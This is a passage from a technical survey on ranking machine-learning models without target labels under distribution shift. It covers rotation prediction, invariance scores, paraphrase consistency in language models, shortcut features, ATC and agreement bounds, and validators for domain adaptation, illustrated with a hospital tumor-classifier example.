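| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | −0.173 | 0.711 | 0.949 |

The matched stand-in ranked the models far better than source performance did on all four pairs. On the first pair, choosing the model with the best source performance gave a regret of 5.5 points in mean average precision, the retrieval score used for this task. Sun and colleagues suggest that source performance did badly partly because the models had overfitted to relatively small source datasets. This would also explain why even a random mix of other datasets did much better. Matching the mix to the target raised the coefficient by another 0.13 to 0.24.

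Re-identification suits this approach because a stand-in dataset can show entirely different people from the target. A classifier needs a stand-in with the same classes, and few such datasets exist for most tasks. The hospital could find one more easily, since slides from any hospital can be labeled as tumor or normal, and it could test its classifiers on the labeled slides most like its own. But the ranking could still be wrong, as Galstyan and colleagues' results on Camelyon17 suggest.

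If no similar dataset exists, a developer could try to make one by altering labeled images to resemble the target. Sun and colleagues tried this with a network that redraws images in the style of another dataset, but it didn't consistently improve the rankings.

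## Experiments with self-supervised tasks and augmentation consistency

The altered datasets in the previous section came from labeled source images. A developer can also alter the unlabeled target images and test a model on what is known about them without labels. If we rotate an image by 90 degrees, we know the angle and can test whether a network predicts it correctly. We also know that the rotated image shows the same object, so if a classifier's prediction changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

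### Predicting rotation

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks on two tasks at once. The tasks share a backbone that contains nearly all of the network's layers. One final layer predicts the image's class, and another predicts how far the image was rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Rotation prediction is self-supervised, because its labels come from the data without human annotation. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

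One way to estimate a network's classification accuracy on a target dataset is to rotate every image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and measure how often the network predicts the angle correctly. A regression fitted on hundreds of altered test sets then converts this rotation accuracy into an estimate of classification accuracy.

Across the altered sets, the Pearson correlation between the two accuracies was 0.977 for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for a ResNet-50 on COCO photos. Deng and colleagues suggest that the accuracies correlate because both tasks use the same features, so a shift that makes those features less suitable lowers both. On three real object datasets, the estimates had a root-mean-square error of 2.7 points, about the same as the 2.8 points from counting predictions with confidence above 0.8. On two datasets of digits, the errors were 8.9 and 16.7 points.

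These correlations follow one network across many datasets. The paper also lists both accuracies for five networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which allows a small check of ranking:

| Network | Class accuracy | Rotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 94.75% | 91.28% |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73% | 88.81% |
| ResNet-26 | 92.84% | 87.84% |
| VGG-11 | 92.53% | 91.32% |
| VGG-19 | 92.51% | 92.07% |

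The Spearman correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy across the networks is −0.6, and the network with the highest rotation accuracy is the least accurate classifier. Five similar networks on source data are weak evidence, but they show that a correlation of 0.98 within each network doesn't make rotation accuracy comparable between networks. Fitting a separate line for each network, as with dataset distance, could correct this if each line also holds on the target data.

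The larger obstacle is that the method changes how a model is trained. The extra task does little harm to class accuracy (about 92.8% for ResNet-26 with or without it), but models from public repositories rarely have a rotation layer, so the hospital would have to retrain its 45 classifiers on the original source data. Someone with access to a model's weights could add a rotation layer to the trained backbone, but the backbone would have learned its features for classification alone, so there would be less reason to expect rotation accuracy and class accuracy to fall together.

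Rotation also has to be recognizable. Deng and colleagues note that even a person may be unable to tell the angle of a ball or an airplane. Tissue patches have no natural upright position either, so rotation accuracy would probably stay near 25% for every tumor classifier. Accuracy on another self-supervised task, solving jigsaw puzzles made from the images, also correlated with class accuracy (0.953 for ResNet-26), but training on it lowered class accuracy by about two points. Training networks to predict an image's colors from a grayscale version made it harder for them to learn the classes.

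### Effective invariance

Checking whether predictions survive a change to the input requires no new layer. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed effective invariance (EI). Let p be the model's confidence on an image and p′ its confidence on an altered version. Then

EI = √(p · p′) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

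Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give 0.6. The model's score is the average over all target images.

"On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization" computes effective invariance (EI) for 150 ImageNet models, using rotated and grayscale images. EI measures how confidently a model makes the same prediction on an image and its transformed version. Spearman's correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.82 on most test sets. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 on ImageNet-A and heavily blurred images, where more than half of the models had less than 20% accuracy.

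Requiring the same predicted class matters on difficult images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, an alternative measure, compares the two full sets of probabilities. When a model is unsure, both sets are nearly flat and therefore similar, even if the top class changes. The divergence had a Pearson correlation with accuracy of −0.861 on ImageNet (a low divergence means high consistency), but only between −0.297 and 0.131 on three shifted datasets. EI's correlation was at least 0.910 on all four datasets.

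### Correcting a prediction with its neighbors

EI still relies on confidence, so a confident mistake that survives rotation gets a high score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, reduce this problem by replacing each input's score with a weighted average over its neighbors. The neighbors of input i are target inputs that the model assigns to the same class after rotation. If qⱼ is the score of neighbor j, the new score is

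vᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ qⱼ / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the model's probabilities for the two rotated inputs. The original score can be confidence, EI, or each input's contribution to DoC or ATC.

In one example, a model misclassifies an image with a confidence of 0.991. Four neighbors have confidences of 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525, with weights of 0.653, 0.766, 0.815 and 0.785, so the new score is 0.431. A second model classifies the image correctly with a confidence of 0.245, but its neighbors raise the score to 0.839, so the correct model now ranks first on this image.

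The table shows the Spearman correlation of target accuracy with the original score, then with the neighbor-averaged score. The pools contain 140 ImageNet models, 101 CIFAR-10 models and 35 iWildCam models.

| Target | Average confidence | EI | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.464 / 0.503 | 0.645 / 0.692 | 0.761 / 0.797 | 0.436 / 0.481 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.625 / 0.736 | 0.814 / 0.931 | 0.862 / 0.894 | 0.887 / 0.946 |
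| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.853 / 0.871 | 0.919 / 0.931 | 0.915 / 0.953 |
| ObjectNet | 0.777 / 0.814 | 0.949 / 0.972 | 0.834 / 0.868 | 0.860 / 0.876 |
| ImageNet-Blur | 0.730 / 0.741 | 0.831 / 0.857 | 0.776 / 0.821 | 0.867 / 0.890 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.501 / 0.513 | 0.884 / 0.881 | 0.979 / 0.984 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.887 / 0.889 | 0.936 / 0.956 | 0.953 / 0.956 | 0.937 / 0.942 |
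| iWildCam | 0.445 / 0.495 | 0.362 / 0.393 | 0.532 / 0.592 | 0.526 / 0.595 |

Using neighbors improves the coefficient almost everywhere, but usually by less than 0.05. The gains are smaller than the example suggests because an overconfident mistake still counts in its neighbors' averages. If all the weights were equal and every input in the predicted class counted as a neighbor, the average over the whole dataset wouldn't change. Any improvement in ranking therefore comes from the unequal weights, which give less influence to predictions unlike the rest of their class. This is consistent with a test on ImageNet-A, where the coefficient for average confidence was 0.446 with equal weights, close to the 0.464 without neighbors.

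This comparison doesn't include source accuracy on its own, but DoC and ATC both use it. Without neighbors, EI beats these two methods only on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, where source accuracy is an excellent guide, EI is clearly worse than both.

### Neighborhood invariance

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, use a simpler score, also called neighborhood invariance. For each target input, they generate ten altered copies and calculate

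μ = the share of copies that the model assigns to their most common class.

If a classifier labels eight copies of a patch as tumor and two as normal, μ is 0.8. The model's score is the average of μ over the target data and, unlike EI, uses only the predicted classes.

They tested 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of source and target domains. Of these, 268 classified images (small photos and digits), 1,945 predicted star ratings for Amazon reviews in ten product categories, and 1,009 judged whether one sentence follows from another, with texts from ten genres. The text models were either convolutional networks (CNNs) trained from scratch or versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

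The table shows Kendall's coefficient between score and target accuracy among models trained on the same domain. The first column uses the best augmentation for each pool, which someone without target labels might not have chosen.

| Pool | Best augmentation | Simple augmentation | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.750 (RandAugment) | 0.202 (flips and crops) | 0.542 |
| Reviews, CNN | 0.677 (SSMBA) | 0.544 (random words) | 0.507 |
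| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.832 (SSMBA) | 0.821 (random words) | 0.698 |
| Sentence pairs, CNN | 0.581 (EDA) | 0.452 (random words) | 0.433 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.789 (EDA) | 0.688 (random words) | 0.570 |

RandAugment applies random combinations of image changes. SSMBA corrupts some words and has a language model fill them in. EDA makes small edits such as replacing, swapping or deleting words.

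Neighborhood invariance outperformed ATC less consistently when a pool mixed architectures. It still scored higher on images (0.794 against 0.689), but on reviews its best augmentation scored 0.588 and ATC scored 0.671. Clinical notes were a much larger shift for the sentence-pair models. On these notes, EDA reached 0.54 for RoBERTa, but no augmentation exceeded 0.25 for the CNNs.

The comparison again leaves out source accuracy. This matters because Ng and colleagues gave some text models wrong training labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. Wrong labels probably lower source accuracy too, so testing on held-out source data might have identified many of the same weak models.

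### A model that always predicts one class

Suppose a tumor classifier labels every patch normal. Its prediction never changes, so its neighborhood invariance is 1, the highest possible value. If half of the hospital's patches contain tumor, its accuracy is 50%. A classifier with 95% accuracy that changes its prediction on one in ten augmented copies has a neighborhood invariance of 0.9, so it ranks below the first classifier.

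EI penalizes the constant classifier only if its confidence is low. If it is certain about every patch, its EI is also 1, and averaging over neighbors doesn't help because the classifier gives them all the same class and confidence. This failure is plausible on Camelyon17, where some classifiers do no better than chance at the new hospital. A dispersity score would detect it, at least when the target classes are roughly balanced.

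### A model trained on the same augmentation

Now suppose the new hospital uses a different stain. Classifier A is right on 90% of the hospital's patches and classifier B on 88%, but only B was trained on rotated patches. B keeps its prediction on 98% of patches when they are rotated and A on 92%, so ranking by rotation consistency wrongly puts B first. Training on rotated patches made B more consistent but didn't prepare it for the new stain.

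The 2022 paper on EI by Deng and colleagues contains some evidence of this problem. They compared 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with strong augmentation to three trained on more real images. The augmented networks followed the general relation between EI and accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A. The three networks trained on more real images followed it on all three sets. Deng and colleagues also expect networks designed to ignore rotation to behave differently from the rest.

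### Matching the augmentation to the shift

An augmentation has to preserve the label, which rules out turning a handwritten 6 upside down. The most useful augmentations also seem to resemble the real shift. The correlation between grayscale invariance and accuracy was 0.940 on ImageNet-R, whose artistic renditions change color and style, compared with 0.868 on ImageNet-V2. EI with rotation did best against DoC and ATC on ObjectNet, where the photographers turned the objects at random.

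The same pattern appears without distribution shift. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) found that training for invariance to cropping gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, while invariance to viewpoint was best on ShapeNet, a dataset of 3D objects.

The size of the change matters too. When Ng and colleagues corrupted more of the words in toy reviews, the correlation first rose and then fell. A single corrupted copy of each review worked almost as well as 100.

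For the hospital, varying the stain colors would resemble the shift better than rotating the patches. But developers who expect stain differences may already have trained some of the classifiers on such variations. The hospital would then need to know how each classifier was trained, because the augmentation that best matches the shift may also unfairly favor the classifiers trained on it.

### Paraphrases and repeated answers

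Consistency can be tested in language models by paraphrasing questions instead of rotating images. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models from 2024 or earlier on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. It measured how often a model chose the same answer for the original question and all five paraphrases. This consistency had a Pearson correlation with accuracy of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models.

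Constant predictions may explain part of the negative correlation. On each of the six benchmarks, four of the small models had the same accuracy to two decimals, between 22% and 27%. We would expect this if each model always chose the same option number. The positive correlation is an imperfect test of ranking because it pools results from different benchmarks, and an easy benchmark can raise both accuracy and consistency.

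Accuracy on the original labeled questions ranked the models much more reliably. Kendall's coefficient between this accuracy and accuracy on the paraphrases was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so a label-free score can add little under this kind of shift. Some paraphrase scores also need labels, such as the one in *RoParQ* (2025), which measures how much a model's accuracy varies between wordings.

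Repeated sampling means giving a model the same question several times. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) defines self-consistency error as the probability that an answer differs from the model's most common one. This is one minus the neighborhood score, computed on repeated answers instead of altered copies, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting, which selects the most common answer, lowered the accuracy of small language models on most hard science problems.

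*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared repeated sampling and paraphrasing with a third method, which adds an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, a remark about tourists visiting a castle comes before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The score is one minus a normalized distance between the model's answers with and without such sentences.

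The experiments measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task from ranking models. On arithmetic problems, the average AUROC over 16 models was 0.917 for added context, 0.861 for repeated sampling and 0.841 for paraphrasing. On high-school statistics questions, the values fell to 0.597, 0.577 and 0.547, and models gave stable but wrong answers to many of the questions.

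Ranking models by their average score on this measure could also place models that ignore the question near the top. The score compares two distributions of answers, so a model that guesses at random in both conditions scores close to 1 because its two distributions are nearly the same. Repeated sampling would detect that model, since its answers to a single question keep changing, but would not detect one that always chooses the first option.

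## Controlled experiments with shortcut features

A classifier that has learned a shortcut can be confident and consistent but wrong. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a Stanford HAI article, gives the example of training photos in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier trained on these photos may call any animal on grass a cow. Constructed datasets let researchers control how often a shortcut matches the label, so they can test whether a proxy changes when the shortcut stops matching.

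### A background model and a shape model

Suppose that in both the source and target data, half of the photos show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal on 95% of source images but on only 50% of target images. Model B predicts from the background alone, with 95% confidence on every image, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Model S predicts from the animal's shape alone, and is 80% confident and 80% accurate on both datasets.

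| | Model B | Model S (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Average confidence on target | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| ATC and DoC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Target agreement with a second model of the same kind | 100% | 68% |
| Class entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Normalized nuclear norm | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Target accuracy | 50% | 80% |

Half of the photos have grass in both datasets, so model B's outputs have the same distribution on both. Its average confidence doesn't fall, and neither does the share of images above its ATC threshold. ATC and DoC therefore equal source accuracy. (For ATC, this assumes that confidence varies slightly between images, since otherwise no threshold could separate 95% of them from the rest.)

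Two background models agree on every image in both datasets, so agreement-on-the-line predicts no loss of accuracy. Two shape models that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images, so they look worse than the background models.

Dispersity doesn't distinguish the models because both predict each class half of the time, so both have the highest possible class entropy. The normalized nuclear norm of such a model equals its confidence, so it also ranks model B higher. Choosing by source accuracy gives a regret of 30 points, and none of these scores corrects that choice.

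### ATC on a two-feature problem

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can estimate accuracy correctly for some models that use a shortcut. Their proof concerns a problem from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Each input has two features:

- The reliable feature x lies between γ and c in class 1 and between −c and −γ in class 0, with all values in the range equally likely.
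- The shortcut s is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the class on more than half of the source examples, but on any share of the target examples.

A linear model computes the score x + r·s, where r is the weight of the shortcut s relative to that of x. It predicts class 1 if the score is positive, and its confidence rises with the score's distance from zero.

A model with r = 0 would make no mistakes, but training usually gives the shortcut some weight. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of skew in the data. The geometric skew comes from having few training examples with conflicting features, so even the closest of them tend to lie some distance from the class boundary. A max-margin classifier can then widen its margin by using the shortcut. The statistical skew causes training with a finite number of steps to leave some weight on the shortcut, even with plenty of data.

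Let γ = 0.1, c = 1.1 and r = 0.5. In class 1, examples whose shortcut matches score at least 0.6, so the model always classifies them correctly. Examples whose shortcut conflicts score x − 0.5, so the model misclassifies the 40% with x below 0.5. Class 0 is symmetric. If 10% of source examples conflict, the source error is 4%.

ATC needs a threshold with 4% of source examples below it. A distance of 0.2 from zero works, because it covers the conflicting examples with x between 0.3 and 0.7, which are 40% of all conflicting examples. The model is right on the half with x above 0.5, but it also makes mistakes above the threshold, on conflicting examples with x between 0.1 and 0.3. These two groups are the same size, so the number of examples below the threshold still equals the number of errors.

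If half of the target examples conflict, both the true error and ATC's estimate rise to 20%. The threshold stays valid because the shift changes how many examples conflict but not how x is distributed among them. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, average confidence, DoC and disagreement between models all gave wrong estimates on this problem.

The theorem's precision depends on the number of conflicting source examples. With 10,000 source examples, of which 5% conflict, it guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is within about 10 points of the true accuracy.

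However, ATC cannot rank models that give the shortcut positive weight any better than source accuracy does here, because source accuracy already ranks them correctly. If such a model is wrong on a share e of conflicting examples, its error on either dataset is e times the share of that dataset's examples that conflict.

### When ATC overestimates accuracy

Garg and colleagues also show that ATC overestimates target accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks. Suppose x goes up to only 0.6 in the target data instead of 1.1, and half of the target examples conflict. The table compares three models that give the shortcut different weights:

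| Shortcut weight r | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 50% | 80% |

For the model with r = 0.5, the smaller range removes many correct predictions with low confidence but keeps all the confident mistakes. The model is now wrong on 80% of conflicting examples, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. With r = 0.7, the model is wrong on every conflicting example, but only 40% of them fall below its threshold. Source accuracy ranks the three models correctly, while ATC gives the worst model as high a score as the best.

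The theorem also requires the model to give x positive weight. Model B gives the reliable feature no weight, so its confidence is the same whether the shape and background match or conflict. Confidence, agreement and dispersity can expose a shortcut only if conflicting evidence changes a model's outputs.

### Worst groups as targets

*ODP-Bench* includes three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds, the target is waterbirds on land. In CelebA it is blond men, and in CheXpert it is women who are ill. Yu and colleagues ranked 30 models on each dataset. The table gives Spearman coefficients, with the range over the seven categories of PACS for comparison.

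| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Single PACS categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 | 0.737 to 0.878 |
| DoC | 0.825 | 0.369 | −0.752 | 0.671 to 0.829 |
| Neighborhood invariance | −0.194 | 0.027 | −0.786 | 0.760 to 0.851 |
| Agreement | 0.473 | 0.162 | −0.530 | 0.677 to 0.916 |
| COT | −0.960 | −0.922 | −0.786 | – |

With 30 models, the correlation between accuracy and an unrelated score has a standard error of about 0.19, so ATC's coefficients on Waterbirds and CheXpert are consistent with no relation. DoC ranked the Waterbirds models well but put the CheXpert models mostly in reverse order.

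Each of these targets also contains just one class, which probably explains much of COT's failure. COT assumes predictions will have the same class proportions as the source data, so a model that correctly labels every bird a waterbird scores worse than one that makes mistakes.

The PACS column helps separate the two problems. Each PACS target also contains a single class but has no strong shortcut, and four of the five methods tested there ranked models fairly well. The fifth, MaNo, had coefficients of only 0.277 to 0.511. Yu and colleagues conclude that shortcuts play a key role in the failures. However, the datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut.

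### Curved relations between groups

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested how accuracy on a majority group relates to accuracy on a minority group. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 models with different architectures, training times and hyperparameters. The majority group made up 90% of the training data and half of the target data.

Three of the datasets had a shortcut. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority group was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The other three datasets also had a minority group, but the label didn't depend on the group.

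Plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy gave a curve in all six datasets. After the probit transform, the points fell close to a straight line on the three datasets without a shortcut but remained curved on the three with a shortcut. Training with a penalty from IRM or on the variance of risks didn't remove the curve on the cats and dogs dataset.

To check that the shortcut was responsible, Liang and colleagues varied its strength in a set of images of birds, planes, cars and horses. The task was to separate things that fly from things on land, and the shortcut was whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. They kept the training set at 10,000 images, 5,000 in each class, and changed only how the vehicles and animals were divided between the classes. The relation curved more as the shortcut got stronger.

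A curve that keeps rising doesn't harm model selection. But with a shortcut, part of the curve can slope downward, so that models with higher majority accuracy have lower minority accuracy. Let M be majority accuracy and m minority accuracy. Then

source accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

target accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

If M rises by one point and m falls by between one and nine points, source accuracy rises while target accuracy falls. For example, a model with M = 90% and m = 70% has 88% source accuracy and 80% target accuracy, while a model with M = 94% and m = 60% has 90.6% source accuracy and 77% target accuracy.

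Liang and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of models. Agreement followed nearly the same curve as accuracy when there was no shortcut, but the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve when there was a shortcut. Predictions from agreement therefore overestimated target accuracy, probably for the same reason as with the two background models.

### Label noise and downward slopes

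A shortcut alone may not reverse the order of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* finds that the reversal in its experiments also required wrong training labels that the models had memorized.

One experiment used a version of Colored MNIST in which the task was to tell whether a digit is below 5. Color partly predicted the label in the source data, but less so in the target data. The researchers gave some digits the wrong label and trained small networks until they fitted every training label. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when more were wrong, networks that were more accurate on the source data were less accurate on the target data.

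The second experiment used satellite images, with the geographic region as the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 models with different architectures, widths, learning rates and weight decay, and compared three cases:

| Training labels | Training accuracy | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 100% | Positive |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | 100% | Negative |
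| Noise with probability 0.5 | Below 100% | Positive, but weaker |

Models in the last group hadn't memorized all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early. A developer who suspects label noise should therefore be wary of using source accuracy to rank models that fit the training labels perfectly.

The proposed explanation is that to fit a wrong label, a model has to give weight to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but distinguish that example from similar ones. These weights may do little harm on source data, but a shift that changes many nuisance features at once can alter the prediction.

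*Accuracy on the wrong line* proves a version of this for linear classifiers. Let the model use k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size. Let a be the average distance by which the shift moves these features against the model's weights, σ the random variation in the shift, and C the model's highest score. If C is at most kτa, the chance that the shift makes the model misclassify an example it had correctly assigned to the positive class is at least

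1 − exp(−Γ), with Γ = k(τa − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = 0.1, a = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the lower bound is 12% for 25 nuisance features and more than 99.9% for 100. In a simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorize. Ranking by source accuracy would therefore select the model trained on more data, even though it is less accurate on the target.

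Downward slopes also occur without constructed shortcuts. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found them on several real-world datasets. They warn that choosing by source accuracy in these cases misses the models that perform best under shift.

### Subsets that a benchmark average hides

On many benchmarks, source and target accuracy may rise together because the shortcuts still work in the target data. Salaudeen, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a target tests reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut's relation to the label has reversed or become much weaker. In that case, source and target accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking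 for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change these relations.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for these failures inside existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images or texts each model classified correctly. They then used an optimization method, OODSelect, to choose a subset of these examples, of a given size, that minimized the correlation between source and target accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models that were not used to choose the subset.

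| Target | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most images, if the gains on the rest are large enough. For example, a model that loses one point on 75% of the images and gains four points on the other 25% is 0.25 points more accurate overall.

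The selected images seem to share some traits. On Terra Incognita, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images looked more like the training photos. Among the X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the whole set (61%).

Choosing examples to lower a correlation will produce some low values by chance, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. The negative correlations weakened but remained when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead selected the images farthest from the source data in CLIP's feature space, they didn't find the negative correlations.

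OODSelect requires target labels, so the hospital couldn't use it to choose a classifier. Source accuracy is still a good guide for a user whose data resemble the whole target set. But if the hospital's patients resemble a subset where the line slopes downward, the hospital could choose a worse classifier by relying on a published line that slopes upward.

### Comparing models that use different features

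Shortcuts are easier to detect when the models in a pool don't all use the same one. In the opening example, models B and S agree on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of source images but only 50% of target images. The drop shows that the relation between background and shape has changed. Comparing two background models would not show this change.

But the drop doesn't show which model has failed. Agreement would also fall to 50% if the background remained reliable and the shape became useless. The predictions on unlabeled data would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to rank the models without assuming which feature is stable.

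Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound uses a critic deliberately trained to contrast with the model being evaluated, but the critic's only input is that model's features or logits. If model B's features contain only the background, whose distribution hasn't changed, no critic can disagree with model B more on target data than on source data. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on model B's error is then 5%, while the true error is 50%.

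A critic that could use both features would reach a disagreement discrepancy of 50 − 23 = 27 points against either model. The bounds would be 32% for model B and 47% for model S, so model B would still rank first. In real networks, the critic may have more information available. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that a new final layer on a network's existing features can perform surprisingly well under shift, which suggests the features often contain more information than the original final layer uses.

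Later papers revise the method. *ODD* (2025) accounts for where the source and target inputs overlap. This wouldn't settle the example here, because every combination of background and shape occurs in both datasets. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) criticizes the losses used to train the critic. If training produces a critic whose discrepancy is too small, the bound may be too low.

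Model S is right on 80% of the target images where the two models disagree, so labeling about ten of those images would probably show that it is better. Labeling the images on which a model is least confident may not work. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows on another two-feature problem that a classifier can be highly confident across a large region where its predictions are wrong, so a method that selects uncertain examples for labeling would miss that region.

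### Checking accuracy by group

The labeled source data can also expose a shortcut if someone knows which feature to check. In the opening example, 5% of source images have a conflicting background. Model B is wrong on all of them, while model S is right on 80%. Even a held-out set of 1,000 source images would include about 50 conflicting ones, enough to make this difference obvious. Model S is the better choice whenever more than 20% of target images conflict.

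Liang and colleagues recommend a similar check, plotting each model's majority accuracy against its minority accuracy before choosing one. This requires group labels, and the groups must reflect how the target data will differ. Even then, the results in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* suggest that worst-group accuracy may not carry over from source to target.

When the groups are unknown, a model's behavior on its training data may reveal them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, assumes that a trained network classifies most examples with the shortcut but has to memorize the exceptions individually. A fixed perturbation of the input therefore flips its predictions on the exceptions far more often than its other predictions. Finding the exceptions takes two predictions per training example and no group labels.

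Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Kumar used the groups for retraining, but a developer could also use them to compare the accuracy of existing models. The groups should come from a model that has memorized its exceptions. Model B would be unsuitable because it hasn't memorized any, so its predictions on conflicting images would be no more fragile than its other predictions.

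## Trials in which a proxy selects or trains the model

Someone who chooses by a proxy uses only the model with the highest score, so a nearly perfect ranking can still lead to a bad choice. If a proxy ranks 1,000 candidates correctly except that it gives the worst one the highest score, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.994.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) uses a similar example to argue for a weighted coefficient, which gives more weight to models with a high score or high accuracy. In one experiment, ranking by low entropy had an ordinary coefficient of 0.845 but a weighted one of 0.247, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same score.

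### Choosing among domain-adapted models

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on both labeled source data and unlabeled target data. The result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and on when training stops, so one training method can produce hundreds of candidate models. Many papers choose among them using target labels, which a real user wouldn't have.

In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed choosing the model by soft neighborhood density (SND) instead. For each target image, SND measures how similar the model's class probabilities are to those for every other target image. It converts the similarities into weights that add up to one and are close to zero for all but the nearest images, then takes the entropy of the weights. An image with 50 equally close neighbors gets log 50, or 3.9, and an image with two gets 0.7. The model's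 score is the average entropy across target images, so it is high when the predictions form dense clusters.

The table shows the target accuracy of the chosen models, averaged over four training methods. In the second column, the target data contain only some of the source classes. The weighted source loss uses importance weighting.

| Chosen by | Same classes | Fewer target classes |
|---|---|---|
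| Worst candidate | 66.4% | 50.7% |
| Source loss | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| Weighted source loss | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| SND | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Best candidate | 75.5% | 67.3% |

SND's regret was 1.2 and 1.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 for source loss. Entropy did worst when the target had fewer classes. In one such case with domain-adversarial training, choosing by entropy gave a model with 35.1% accuracy, while choosing by SND gave one with 70.8%. The training had matched target images to the wrong source classes, and the model chosen by entropy was confident about them.

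Musgrave and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SND in a much larger test. They trained networks with ten adaptation methods and 100 random settings per method, and saved 1,000,000 checkpoints over 31 pairs of source and target domains. SND consistently ranked these checkpoints worse than every other score did, possibly because it assumes that a model has learned the source task well. Saito and colleagues tried four or five values of one setting per method, whereas Musgrave and colleagues also varied the weight of the source loss between 0 and 1, which probably produced some models that had barely learned the source task.

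Source accuracy was the best score for six of the ten methods, but the models it selected were 3.3 to 6.3 points less accurate on the target data than those selected by target accuracy. For the other four methods, the gap with the best score was 1.7 to 2.7 points. In three of those four, the best score was ClassAMI, which clusters the images by their features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. These gaps are averages over the five training runs that each score ranked highest. They understate the gap to expect without target labels, because Musgrave and colleagues used those labels to find the best of 35 scores for each method.

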